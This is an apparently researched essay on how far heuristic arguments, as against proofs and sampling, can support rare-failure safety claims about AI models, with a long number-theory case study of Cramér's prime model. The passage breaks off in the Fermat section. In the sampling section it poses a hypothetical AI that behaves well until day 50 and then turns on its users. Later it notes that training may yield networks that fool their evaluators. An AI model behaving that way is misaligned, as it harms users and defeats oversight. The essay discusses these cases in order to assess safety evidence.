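# How reliable heuristic arguments are as evidence about the safety of AI models

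## Proofs, tests and heuristic arguments as evidence

A heuristic argument supports a mathematical or computational claim without proving it, and further facts can overturn it. Number theorists have used such arguments for about a century to predict things like how many primes of some special kind lie below a given limit, often long before anyone could prove the answer. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of them now hope to use heuristic arguments to estimate how often a neural network will do something dangerous, including things no one has yet seen it do.

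A safety claim about a widely used model may need to be as strong as "this model gives a catastrophic output less than once in a billion uses". *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur thousands of times a day, and a one-in-a-billion behaviour two or three times.

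Someone who wants to support the claim can try to prove it. They can also sample, running the model on random inputs and counting the failures. Or they can argue from how the model works that failures should be that rare, while admitting that they may have overlooked something.

### What a proof would have to rule out

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and control systems, does not carry over easily to large language models. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution over its vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary and answers L tokens long, a single prompt has V^L possible answers. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens,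 that is about 10^470, which is too many to check.

Nazeri and colleagues can prove a lower bound on the rate of harmful answers. They search for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities of those they find, and the true rate cannot be lower than this sum. A safety claim needs an upper bound, though, and proving one requires accounting for all the answers nobody has looked at.

A cleverer proof would skip the enumeration and work from the network's internal structure. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation behind much of the work on heuristic arguments for AI, considers this unworkable for large networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the reason: a proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that are incidental to what the network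 does. Each one enters the proof as an error term, the proof has to assume the worst about it, and the bound gets looser and looser. (For a small network trained on a toy task, researchers did manage to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The shorter the proof, the weaker the bound.)

More generally, proving a model safe requires, among other things, proving that it contains no harmful structure. "Structure" here means any relation among the parts of a problem or network that makes it wrong to treat those parts as unrelated. Proving that structure is absent is hard even in clean mathematical settings. The digits of π look random, for example, but a proof that they are has long been considered out of reach. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives another example. One can estimate how a gas spreads through a box by treating its molecules as unrelated,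 but that method would give completely wrong answers about a physical system in which life arose. Proving the estimate for a large system therefore requires, in effect, proving that life is rare there.

### What a clean test shows

Sampling needs no understanding of the model at all, which is its great attraction. Its weakness shows up in a short calculation. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each run, and that N independent runs produce no failure. The probability of such a clean record is

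(1 − p)^N.

How large could p be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty fluke? Set (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and take logarithms: N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/N. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate lies below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version that gives about 3.7/N, which changes nothing that matters here.)

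Supporting "less than once in a billion" this way takes three billion runs without a failure, and a person or a program has to judge each one. Current benchmarks are far smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts bounds the rate of harm at 0.57%, and a clean result on 2,100 prompts bounds it at 0.14%, or one in 701. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 prompts has a 97.9% chance of passing a test of 2,100 prompts without a failure. Such tests are still useful for finding more common harms, and Kaur does not conclude otherwise. If a harm occurs in one answer out of a hundred, 299 prompts are enough to catch it at least once with 95% probability.

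The derivation also assumed that the N runs were independent. Benchmark prompts usually are not, because their makers write many variants of a few templates. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction that Kaur applies reduces the 2,100 prompts to the equivalent of about 620 independent ones.

The 3/N bound also holds only for the kind of input used in the test. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Mark Xu about this research in 2023, gave the example of an AI system that checks the date, behaves well through day 49 and turns on its users on day 50. Suppose its developers train and test it only up to day 40. Even if they ran it three billion times, the bound would be correct only for days 1 to 40.

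Sampling can be more efficient than this. Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the half-written answers by how likely each looks to end in harm. They then copy the likelier ones and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The final weights of the harmful answers add up to an unbiased estimate of the probability of harm, however crude the grouping, and the method can take far less computation than plain sampling. But the saving depends on early signs, so a failure that shows none in the half-written answer still takes about as much computation to find. The method also works on a fixed prompt, so it doesn't help with day 50.

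### Presuming independence

Christiano and colleagues isolate the ingredient that most heuristic arguments share, and name it the presumption of independence. Suppose you have estimates of the probabilities of A and of B, and know nothing about how A and B are related. Then estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B),

and revise the estimate if you later notice a relation. The same rule for two uncertain quantities X and Y is E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y], where E stands for the average. Someone writing a proof has to exclude every possible relation. Someone making a heuristic estimate starts from none and adds the ones that people point out, which is why the estimate is so much easier to get and so much easier to upset.

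They would like to write a program that does this. A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. A *heuristic estimator* takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ about it, and always returns a number, its best estimate of X given those arguments. It takes a set because no single argument settles the question. For example, Alice may give a reason to raise the estimate and Bob a reason to lower it.

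A heuristic estimate should be revised when someone finds a relation it didn't account for. For example, a circuit made of logic gates outputs 1 exactly when twenty internal bits are all 1, and each bit is 1 half the time. With no known relation among the bits, the estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 is 2^−20, about one in a million. If somebody then shows that two of the bits are almost always equal, there are effectively only nineteen separate conditions, and the estimate doubles to 2^−19. If all twenty turned out to be copies of one bit, the estimate would rise to one half.

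Accounting for correlation can also lower an estimate. In another circuit from Christiano and colleagues, the last gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and each input is 1 with probability 3/8. If the inputs were independent, the gate would output 1 with probability (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. But both inputs depend on a shared bit earlier in the circuit and tend to match, so the true probability is 25%.

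No satisfactory estimator of this kind existed in 2022. Christiano and colleagues listed properties that one should have, but knew of none that had them all. The properties include that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates (linearity), and that the estimate of X is not negative when the estimator is given a proof that X is at least zero (respect for proofs). *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes an algorithm that has both of these properties, but its drawbacks show that the two are too weak to single out reasonable estimators. Whether a heuristic argument is good therefore remains largely a matter of judging whether the people who made it would have noticed a relation if there had been one.

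Even sound arguments can mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to favour either value, so the best estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has made the estimate worse. This can happen by chance, but Christiano and colleagues add that anyone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to look harder for arguments that lower the estimated risk.

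### Three one-in-a-million conditions

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that inspects a model's outputs and flags one as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds with probability 10^−6, so if the three are independent, a catastrophe has probability 10^−18. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, which is more than a million years of ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million runs in total.

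The whole saving comes from the independence of the conditions. Neyman and colleagues suppose that somebody understands the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent. Someone making a heuristic argument would more often assume this because nobody has found a connection.

Suppose the presumption of independence is as wrong as it can be, because one rare kind of input triggers all three conditions together. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^−6, a trillion times higher. A benchmark of 2,100 prompts would almost certainly show no catastrophes in either case. Ten million runs would separate the two, since full correlation should produce about ten catastrophes. Partial correlation is much harder to detect. If some shared cause brings about the other two conditions in one out of every million cases where the first holds, catastrophe has probability 10^−12. Each condition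 on its own still looks like a one-in-a-million event, but the independence estimate of 10^−18 is too low by a factor of a million. No feasible test could expose the error, because it would take trillions of runs, or several years of ChatGPT's entire traffic.

The independence assumption may not need to hold exactly if the claim was only "less than once in a billion". That claim still holds as long as the shared cause operates in fewer than one in a thousand of the cases where the first condition holds. But by the rule of three, establishing this by testing takes about 3,000 such cases. At one case per million runs, that means three billion runs, the same number needed to test the original claim directly. Testing the independence assumption takes fewer runs only if someone can produce inputs that meet the first condition on demand and can also say how representative those inputs are.

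Long before language models, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered safety systems that run several separately written versions of a program and rely on them to fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability such systems need.

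The figure of 10^−18 should therefore not be read as a degree of confidence. Christiano and colleagues state that a heuristic probability covers only chance and leaves out the possibility that someone will discover a relation. If a reader gives the independence argument 99% credence and puts the remaining 1% on full correlation, their overall probability of catastrophe per use is about 0.01 × 10^−6 = 10^−8, or ten times the one-in-a-billion threshold. Almost all of that probability comes from the reader's doubt about the argument.

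Heuristic estimates can also be too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined an existing method for estimating how often a small language model outputs a given rare token, at true rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The method takes the internal numbers that the model computes just before it picks a token, splits them into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if the two were independent. It first transforms the numbers so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially in their extreme values. The estimates were mostly too high. Overestimating is the better error for a safety estimate, but presuming independence does not ensure that errors will be in that direction.

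### Deducing from the workings, inferring from the behaviour

Sampling is inductive: one observes some of a system's behaviour and infers that the rest will be similar. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants deductive estimates, which work forward from the system's parts to what the system will do. Its researchers call such estimates *mechanistic*. They have no formal definition of the term, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a working one: a mechanistic estimate never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the components of a model as well as to the whole model.

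In the essay's example from number theory, each whole number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value over the numbers up to 2^30, roughly a billion. Suppose a sample of 100 numbers contains 60 with the value +1 and 40 with −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/100 = 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the values are evenly split and unrelated to one another, so its estimate begins at zero. The 100 computed values don't change its estimates for the other numbers, so its estimate of the average moves only to 20/2^30, about 0.00000002.

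This can look like wilful blindness, and the essay concedes that such an estimator could perform terribly if its presumptions are false. The centre is betting that whenever this happens, there is a reason that somebody could find and give to the estimator as an argument. It also conjectures that, given the right explanation, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, which it calls the matching sampling principle.

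For common behaviour, sampling is plainly better evidence than a heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues themselves say that seeing a circuit output 1 on a thousand random inputs is far more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because no overlooked consideration can undo it. But the thousand runs don't explain why the circuit outputs 1, and they would have given the same results even if someone had scrambled the circuit beyond analysis.

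To predict rare failures or behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, one needs to know why the model behaves well. In the day-50 case, Xu replied to Filan that any explanation of the system's good behaviour during training has to include the date check and the fact that it gave the same result every time. Someone with that explanation would know when the good behaviour stops without having seen a failure. This requires that somebody can find the explanation inside a large network.

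### Why mathematics is a place to check

No test can confirm the predictions that matter most for safety, so a track record for heuristic arguments has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from mathematics. People have long used the presumption of independence to make mathematical predictions, and a proof or counterexample eventually settles many of them. We can then count the successes and, more usefully, examine the failures closely.

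In a rough survey, Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. Harald Cramér's random model of the primes was enough by itself for about 30%. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since without a formal standard nobody can say how easy it is to construct equally convincing arguments for false statements. The survey also covered only unsolved problems, so it shows how often such arguments are available but not how often they are right, which can only be checked on settled cases.

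The record of heuristic arguments also doesn't automatically carry over to AI models. Nobody arranged the primes, but training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters until its behaviour looks good to the people judging it. The centre acknowledges in its own essay that this may quite possibly produce parameters that fool them. If a relation in a network breaks an independence assumption, training may have put it there. Cryptography and software engineering are closer to this situation than number theory is, because people build the objects in question and sometimes attack them.

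## The random model of the primes

The best-known use of the presumption of independence in mathematics is a model of the prime numbers that Harald Cramér introduced in the mid-1930s. He started from the prime number theorem, which implies that near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The density is about one in 18 near 10^8 and one in 41 near 10^18. Cramér's model replaces the primes with a random set that includes each number n from 3 upward with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Any property that almost every such set has becomes a conjecture about the real primes.

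The model shows what to expect of the primes if one knows only how common they are. Nobody thinks the primes are really random, and in ninety years of using the model, mathematicians have found in some detail where it goes wrong.

### Twin primes, and an impossible prediction

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In the model, n and n + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln n · ln(n+2)), which is very nearly 1/(ln n)². Adding this up over all n below x gives the expected number of twin primes:

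∫₂ˣ dt/(ln t)², or roughly x/(ln x)² when x is very large.

The integral grows without limit as x increases, so the model predicts infinitely many twin primes. For x = 10^8 the integral is about 333,500 and the true number of pairs is 440,312, so the naive prediction has the right order of magnitude but is about a quarter too low.

But the same calculation can be applied to n and n + 1. It predicts about 333,500 pairs of consecutive numbers below 10^8 that are both prime, and infinitely many overall. There is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The model leaves out divisibility, so about half of its "primes" are even. Parity is the simplest example of an obstruction, a provable reason why some cases that a random model allows cannot occur.

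### Correcting for the small primes

To correct the model, we take each small prime p and calculate the error in the model's probability that p divides neither n nor n + 2. Following George Pólya, Pintz (2007) sets out this calculation in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*.

The first case is p = 2. Since n + 2 is odd whenever n is, both are odd half of the time. Two unrelated numbers would both be odd only a quarter of the time, so the estimate has to go up by a factor of 2.

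For p = 3, independence gives a chance of (2/3)² = 4/9 that 3 divides neither number. But if n leaves remainder 0 then 3 divides n, and if n leaves remainder 1 then 3 divides n + 2. Only remainder 2 is left, so the true chance is 1/3, and the correction factor is (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For p = 5 the true chance is 3/5 and independence gives 16/25, so the factor is 15/16. For any odd prime p it is

(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

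The factors get close to 1 very quickly. Multiplying in the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 one at a time gives 2, then 1.5, 1.406, 1.367 and 1.354, and the product over all primes settles at about 1.3203. (Multiplying the factors is another independence step, but here the independence is a theorem: over a long range, the remainders that numbers leave on division by different primes are unrelated.)

In 1923, before Cramér proposed his model, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood used a completely different method to conjecture the same formula. The agreement between the two methods on the constant is some evidence that neither leaves out anything important.

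The method also works for pairs that differ by some other number h. If p divides h, then p divides both members of a pair or neither, and the factor rises to p/(p − 1). Pairs of primes that differ by 6 should therefore be about twice as common as twin primes, and they are. If h is odd, the factor for 2 is zero, which removes the impossible prediction about consecutive numbers.

| Quantity | Naive model | Corrected model | True value |
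|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs n, n + 1 below 10^8, both prime | about 333,500 | 0 | 1 |
| Twin primes below 10^8 | about 333,500 | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| Ways to write 10^8 as a sum of two primes | about 165,600 | about 291,600 | 291,400 |

The corrected prediction for twin primes is off by 56. If the pairs occurred at random, a count of about 440,000 would typically differ from its expected value by about √440,000, or 660. The count in this range therefore shows no sign of any structure beyond divisibility by small primes.

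### Goldbach's conjecture

The last line of the table concerns Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. An even number N can be split into two parts in about N/2 ways, ignoring order. For most splits, the chance that both parts are prime is close to 1/(ln N)², so the naive model gives about N/(2(ln N)²) ways to write N as a sum of two primes.

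The corrections work as they do for twin primes. If N is even, the two numbers that add up to N are both even or both odd, which gives a factor of 2. An odd prime that doesn't divide N contributes the same factor as before, and one that divides N contributes p/(p − 1). The correction for an even number is therefore never below 1.32. For 10^8, which is divisible by 5, it is 1.76.

Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have checked Goldbach's conjecture by computer for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. Just above that limit ln N is about 42.8, so the expected number of representations is at least

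1.32 × (4 × 10^18) / (2 × 42.8²) ≈ 1.4 × 10^15.

If the representations occur independently, the chance that there are none is about e^(−1.4 × 10^15). Larger even numbers have more expected representations, and their chances of having none shrink so fast that the sum over all of them is only about a thousand times the first term. As a decimal, that sum has more than 600 trillion zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. Even someone who had checked by hand only up to 1,000 could have put the chance of a later counterexample below one in ten thousand.

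For the odd number 100,000,001, the naive model predicts about 165,600 representations as a sum of two primes, and a chance of e^(−165,600) that there are none. There are in fact none, because an odd number can be the sum of two primes only if one of them is 2, and the other would be 99,999,999, which is divisible by 9.

The tiny probability of a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is therefore right only if there are no obstructions beyond those already in the calculation. Anyone less than certain of that should doubt the conjecture correspondingly more. The computer search matters mainly because it reduces this doubt, since any unknown obstruction would have to produce no counterexample among the first two billion billion even numbers.

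### What mathematicians have proved

By mid-November 2026 there were conditional proofs of the twin prime conjecture, and of Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers beyond some unspecified size, but no unconditional proof of either. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (Gou, Wang and Xu, 2026) derives both, with exactly the constants that Hardy and Littlewood predicted. A mathematician named Lee had announced the twin prime case shortly before. The paper assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the Ratios Conjecture, which predicts certain averages of the functions that number theorists use to study primes. The generalized Riemann hypothesis has since been settled by a machine-checked proof, announced on 20 November and recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The Ratios Conjecture itself comes from a heuristic recipe, so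 these results show that one heuristic prediction implies another. If the Hardy–Littlewood count of twin primes were wrong, the Ratios Conjecture would be wrong too.

The corrected model's predictions have been fully proved in a setting that closely resembles the whole numbers. Polynomials with coefficients in a finite number system also factor into "primes", and one can count the pairs of primes with a given sum or difference. Gou and colleagues prove that these counts match the corrected prediction whenever the number system has an odd number of elements greater than 10^200. Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman had already proved this for many such systems.

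Weaker results are known for whole numbers. Chen Jingrun proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved in September 2026 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Goldbach's conjecture would imply this, because primes have one prime factor, but many other numbers also have an odd number of prime factors.

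Progress on small gaps has been faster. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. James Maynard soon lowered this bound to 600, and the Polymath project, an online collaboration, lowered it to 246 in 2014. Stadlmann (2026) reached 240 by a new method in *Bounded gaps between primes*. Within days the company Axiom Math announced a bound of 212, Anthropic 188, and the statistician Weijie Su, working with GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI, 186. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the record would not last long.

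These methods are unlikely to get down to a gap of 2. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) notes that Polymath reached a gap of 6 by assuming a strong unproved statement about how evenly primes are distributed. Going further is hard because sieves, the main tool here, cannot by themselves distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. Number theorists call this the parity barrier. It is a weakness of the proof technique and gives no reason to doubt that there are infinitely many twin primes.

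### How long the gaps can get

Cramér built his model to study large gaps. Near x, the chance that L tosses in a row all come up composite is

(1 − 1/ln x)^L ≈ e^(−L/ln x).

For L = c(ln x)², the probability that a run of L consecutive composites begins at a given number near x is about x^(−c). There are about x places where such a run could begin, so the expected number of runs is about x^(1−c), which is large if c is below 1 and tiny if c is above 1. The longest gap between primes below x should therefore be about (ln x)². Cramér proved the corresponding statement for his random sequences and conjectured it for the primes.

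For x = 10^18, the predicted longest gap is about 1,700, and the actual longest gap is 1,442. The proven upper bounds are much weaker. *A generalization of the Dirichlet approximation theorem for affine actions* (2026) cites Cramér's bound, a constant times √x · ln x, which is on the order of 40 billion for this x. Cramér's proof assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so the bound became unconditional only in November 2026. Before that, according to *Degree Lower Bounds for Symmetric Boolean Functions* (2026), the best established bound was of order x^0.525, with an improvement to x^0.52 claimed in 2025.

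In the other direction, Freiberg (2026), in *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve*, describes the strongest result, a proof that OpenAI attributes to GPT-6 Astra. It shows that the longest gap is at least some constant times

ln x · (ln ln x)² · ln ln ln ln x / (ln ln ln x)².

The proven lower bound on the largest gap between primes up to x grows only slightly faster than the average gap, ln x. The proven upper bound is tens of millions of times larger than any gap observed. The heuristic value, (ln x)², lies between these bounds, and so far the model and the data are the only reasons to prefer it to other values in that range.

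### Maier's theorem

By the middle of the century, number theorists agreed that the model failed on questions that depended on divisibility by small primes, such as how many pairs of primes differ by 1 or 2, and that they had to add corrections manually. They expected these corrections to cancel out in counts of the primes in an interval. Pintz describes this as the general belief for about fifty years, but Helmut Maier proved it wrong in 1985.

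Consider an interval that starts at x and has length (ln x)³. The model predicts about (ln x)² primes in it, with a typical random error of about the square root of that, ln x. Among all the intervals that start below x, the unluckiest should have an error about √(2 ln x) times the typical one. As a fraction of the expected count, this worst error is

ln x · √(2 ln x) / (ln x)² = √(2/ln x),

which shrinks to zero as x grows. So in the model every interval of this kind, if it lies far enough out, contains very nearly the predicted number of primes. The same holds for any exponent above 2 in place of 3.

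The random model predicts that, for any fixed exponent λ > 2, an interval of length (log x)^λ starting at x contains about (log x)^(λ−1) primes once x is large enough. Maier showed that this is false for the real primes. For every such λ, there are arbitrarily large x where the interval contains too many primes, and others where it contains too few, by a percentage that depends on λ but does not shrink as x grows.

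The small primes are the cause after all. Let P be the product of all the primes up to some limit z, and look at the numbers just after a multiple of P. Each has the form mP + j, and a prime up to z divides mP + j exactly when it divides j. The numbers with no prime factor up to z (the only ones here that can be prime) therefore fall in the same pattern as they do just after 0, and that pattern is unusual for the number line as a whole.

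To see how unusual, take an interval of length z². Any composite number below z² has a prime factor below z, so the candidates among the first z² numbers are just 1 and the primes between z and z². There are about 0.5 · z²/ln z of these. An average interval of the same length contains about

z² · (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5) … (1 − 1/p) ≈ 0.56 · z²/ln z

candidates, where p is the largest prime up to z. An interval just after a multiple of P thus has only 0.5/0.56 ≈ 0.89 times the usual number. Patrick Gallagher had proved a result implying that, averaged over many multiples of P, each candidate is as likely to be prime here as elsewhere. A shortage of 11% in candidates then means a shortage of 11% in primes. For other interval lengths the ratio can be above 1, and A. A. Buchstab had worked out in 1937 how it varies.

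No table of primes shows the effect. With z = 10,000, the first 10^8 numbers contain about 5.76 million candidates, compared with about 6.1 million in an average interval, so the shortage is still only about 5%. Even then, the product P has about 4,300 digits, whereas Oliveira e Silva's search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture stopped at numbers with 19 digits.

Number theorists knew that the small primes break independence, and Hardy and Littlewood had shown how to correct for it before the model existed. Pintz argues that anyone who had combined such a correction with Buchstab's 1937 result could have predicted Maier's theorem decades earlier. The mistake was to assume that a known relation would not matter for this kind of question, and people had little reason to check because the model agreed well with the data.

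Andrew Granville later proposed a natural repair, in which every number with a prime factor up to z is always composite and the remaining numbers get a higher chance of being prime, to keep the overall density right. Maier's irregularities then appear in the model too.

The repair also changes the prediction for large gaps. In an interval of length about (ln x)² that starts just after a multiple of P, only 0.89 times the usual number of tosses can come up prime. The interval can therefore be 1/0.89 times as long and still have the same chance of containing no primes at all. There are fewer such starting points, but if z is small compared with ln x there are still nearly enough to leave the exponent in Cramér's calculation unchanged. Gaps should thus reach at least

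2e^(−γ) · (ln x)² ≈ 1.12 · (ln x)²

infinitely often, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

The known gaps are not enough to tell whether 1 or 1.12 is right. Leaving aside the gaps after 2, 3 and 7, the largest ratio of a gap to (ln x)² in complete searches up to 2^64 is 0.92, for the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371.

### Pintz's contradiction

A few years after Maier's discovery, Pintz noticed another conflict, this one involving the total count of primes up to x. He did not publish it until 2007.

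If each prime p counts as ln p instead of 1, the total up to x should be close to x. In the model, the number n contributes ln n with probability 1/ln n, and otherwise nothing. Its average contribution is 1 and its average squared contribution is (ln n)² · (1/ln n) = ln n, so its variance is ln n − 1. The contributions are independent, so their variances add. The variance of the total is therefore about x · ln x, and the typical error should be about √(x · ln x).

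The typical error for the real primes is only about √x. The primes are more evenly spread than independent coin tosses would make them. For the ordinary count of primes up to 10^18, the model gives a typical error of about 155 million, while the actual error of the smooth estimate ∫ dt/ln t is about 22 million.

Cramér proved the √x result in 1920, fifteen years before he proposed the model. His proof assumed the Riemann hypothesis, but the model would conflict with the actual primes even if the hypothesis were false, because the real errors would then sometimes be much larger than the model allows.

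Granville's repair does not help here. Removing the numbers with a prime factor up to z lowers the variance by only a constant factor unless z is close to √x. At z = √x the variance is zero, but only because every number below x with no prime factor up to √x is prime, so the model has no randomness left.

Pintz proves a more general result, which covers any model that has a set of candidates, including all the real primes, and uses an independent coin toss for each one. The variance of the total in such a model can be small enough only if nearly all the candidates are real primes. A model that leaves anything substantial to chance can therefore get the total right only if its tosses depend on one another.

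The error is tiny in practice, affecting only about the ninth digit of the number of primes up to 10^18. But the real counts vary more than the model predicts in Maier's short intervals, and less than it predicts over the whole range up to x. One therefore cannot make the model safe to use by assuming that it always understates, or always overstates, how irregular the primes are.

### Small biases

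Every prime greater than 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and neither the model nor the Hardy–Littlewood corrections favour one over the other. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that remainder 3 is slightly more common. Below 10^8 there are 2,880,950 primes with remainder 3 and 2,880,504 with remainder 1, a lead of 446. Published counts used in *On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, 2026) show that remainder 3 is ahead everywhere between 463 and 3 million except in two stretches, one just below 27,000 and one between about 617,000 and 634,000.

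The bias comes from the squares of primes, which (apart from 4) all leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. If the count includes powers of primes, with each square counting one half, the two remainders balance up to fluctuations. The primes themselves must therefore lean towards remainder 3 to offset the squares. There are 1,229 primes below 10,000, so their squares contribute about 614 to the count up to 10^8. The observed lead of 446 is of similar size, and the fluctuations are large enough to explain the difference.

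The fluctuations are also large enough to reverse the lead sometimes. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that primes with remainder 3 when divided by 4 are in the lead 99.59% of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their calculation also assumed a kind of independence among the numbers that govern the fluctuations.

Chebyshev's own conjecture used a weighted count, in which the primes' weights shrink smoothly beyond a certain size instead of dropping to zero at a limit. It is equivalent to one case of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, so it is now proved. In 1988 Akio Fujii conjectured that remainder 3 would also stay ahead however sharply the weights cut off. Neroli disproves this. An exponent controls how sharply Fujii's weights cut off, and once it passes about 20.4, the lead switches infinitely often. Earlier work had shown that, for exponents up to almost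 exactly that point, remainder 3 stays ahead if and only if the same case of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true.

A larger bias went unnoticed for much longer. In 2016 Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan looked at the last digits of consecutive primes. Every prime beyond 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, each about equally often. If consecutive primes were unrelated, a prime ending in 1 would be followed by another ending in 1 about a quarter of the time. Among the first hundred million primes, this happens 18.5% of the time. The next prime's last digit is 3 in 29.7% of cases, 7 in 30.0% and 9 in 21.8%.

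The order of the endings explains part of this. Between one number ending in 1 and the next, there are numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9, and any of them might be prime. If we randomly and independently label numbers with these four endings as prime, at the density of primes in this range, a prime ending in 1 is followed by another ending in 1 about 20% of the time. But this model also makes 3 clearly the most common next digit, well ahead of 7, while in the real primes 7 is slightly ahead of 3.

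Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan traced the rest of the bias to the Hardy–Littlewood factors, which make some differences between primes more common than others. They conjectured that the bias fades very slowly as the primes grow. The factors had been published more than ninety years earlier, and anyone with a computer could have found the bias by counting the last digits of consecutive primes.

### Scoring the record

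Paul Christiano has roughly sorted the 80 or so open number-theory problems on Wikipedia's list that have a heuristic argument in their favour. About 30, including Goldbach's conjecture, follow from Cramér's model, another 9 from slightly more elaborate random models, and about 8 from simple counting arguments about equations in whole numbers. He estimated that about 30 more have other, more varied arguments, by sampling problems and checking how often an argument could be found within an hour. That left about 20 problems without an argument, and he guessed that more work would produce one for most or all of them.

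Only settled conjectures can show how often heuristic arguments are right, and they are not a fair sample. Mathematicians can more often settle a question when the problem has special structure, which also makes the presumption of independence fail. Proving that structure is absent is hard, which is why Goldbach's conjecture is still open even though hardly anyone doubts it. On this account, the settled cases would make heuristic arguments look less reliable than they are.

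Other kinds of selection make heuristic arguments look more reliable than they are. People seldom publish a conjecture that disagrees with the first few thousand cases, so many bad heuristic arguments go uncounted. A false conjecture can also seem true for a very long time if its exceptions lie among numbers with thousands of digits. Without Maier's proof, the predicted counts of primes in short intervals would still seem correct.

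The score also depends on which version of an argument one counts. The naive model's count of twin primes is wrong by a quarter, while the corrected model's is almost exactly right. It seems fair to credit the corrected one, since Hardy and Littlewood published the formula in 1923 without having seen the count at 10^8. Granville's constant deserves less credit as a prediction, because he revised the model after Maier showed that it failed. The prediction about the last digits of consecutive primes deserves an intermediate amount of credit, because the formula was old but nobody had applied it to that question until the counts looked odd.

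Measuring the success rate of these heuristic arguments properly would require a list of predictions recorded before anyone knew the answers, including any corrections people had thought of by then. No one seems to have kept such a list for number theory. Uncorrected first attempts would succeed less often than arguments that experts have spent decades repairing, and a heuristic estimate for a newly trained AI model would be much closer to a first attempt.

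## Fermat, Euler and circle packings: when algebra breaks independence

A heuristic argument about an equation in whole numbers usually counts the candidates, estimates the chance that each is a solution and adds up the chances, without any of the corrections that the model of the primes needed. The standard example is Fermat's last theorem, which states that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof took 129 pages. The heuristic argument takes a few lines and gives the right answer for every exponent except 3.

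### Counting solutions to Fermat's equation

Fix n and z. Both x and y have to be smaller than z, so there are about z²/2 pairs to try, ignoring order. The sums x^n + y^n lie between 2 and 2z^n. If nothing makes them favour or avoid the value z^n, each sum equals it with a probability of roughly 1/z^n, and the expected number of solutions for this z is a constant times

z² / z^n = z^(2−n).

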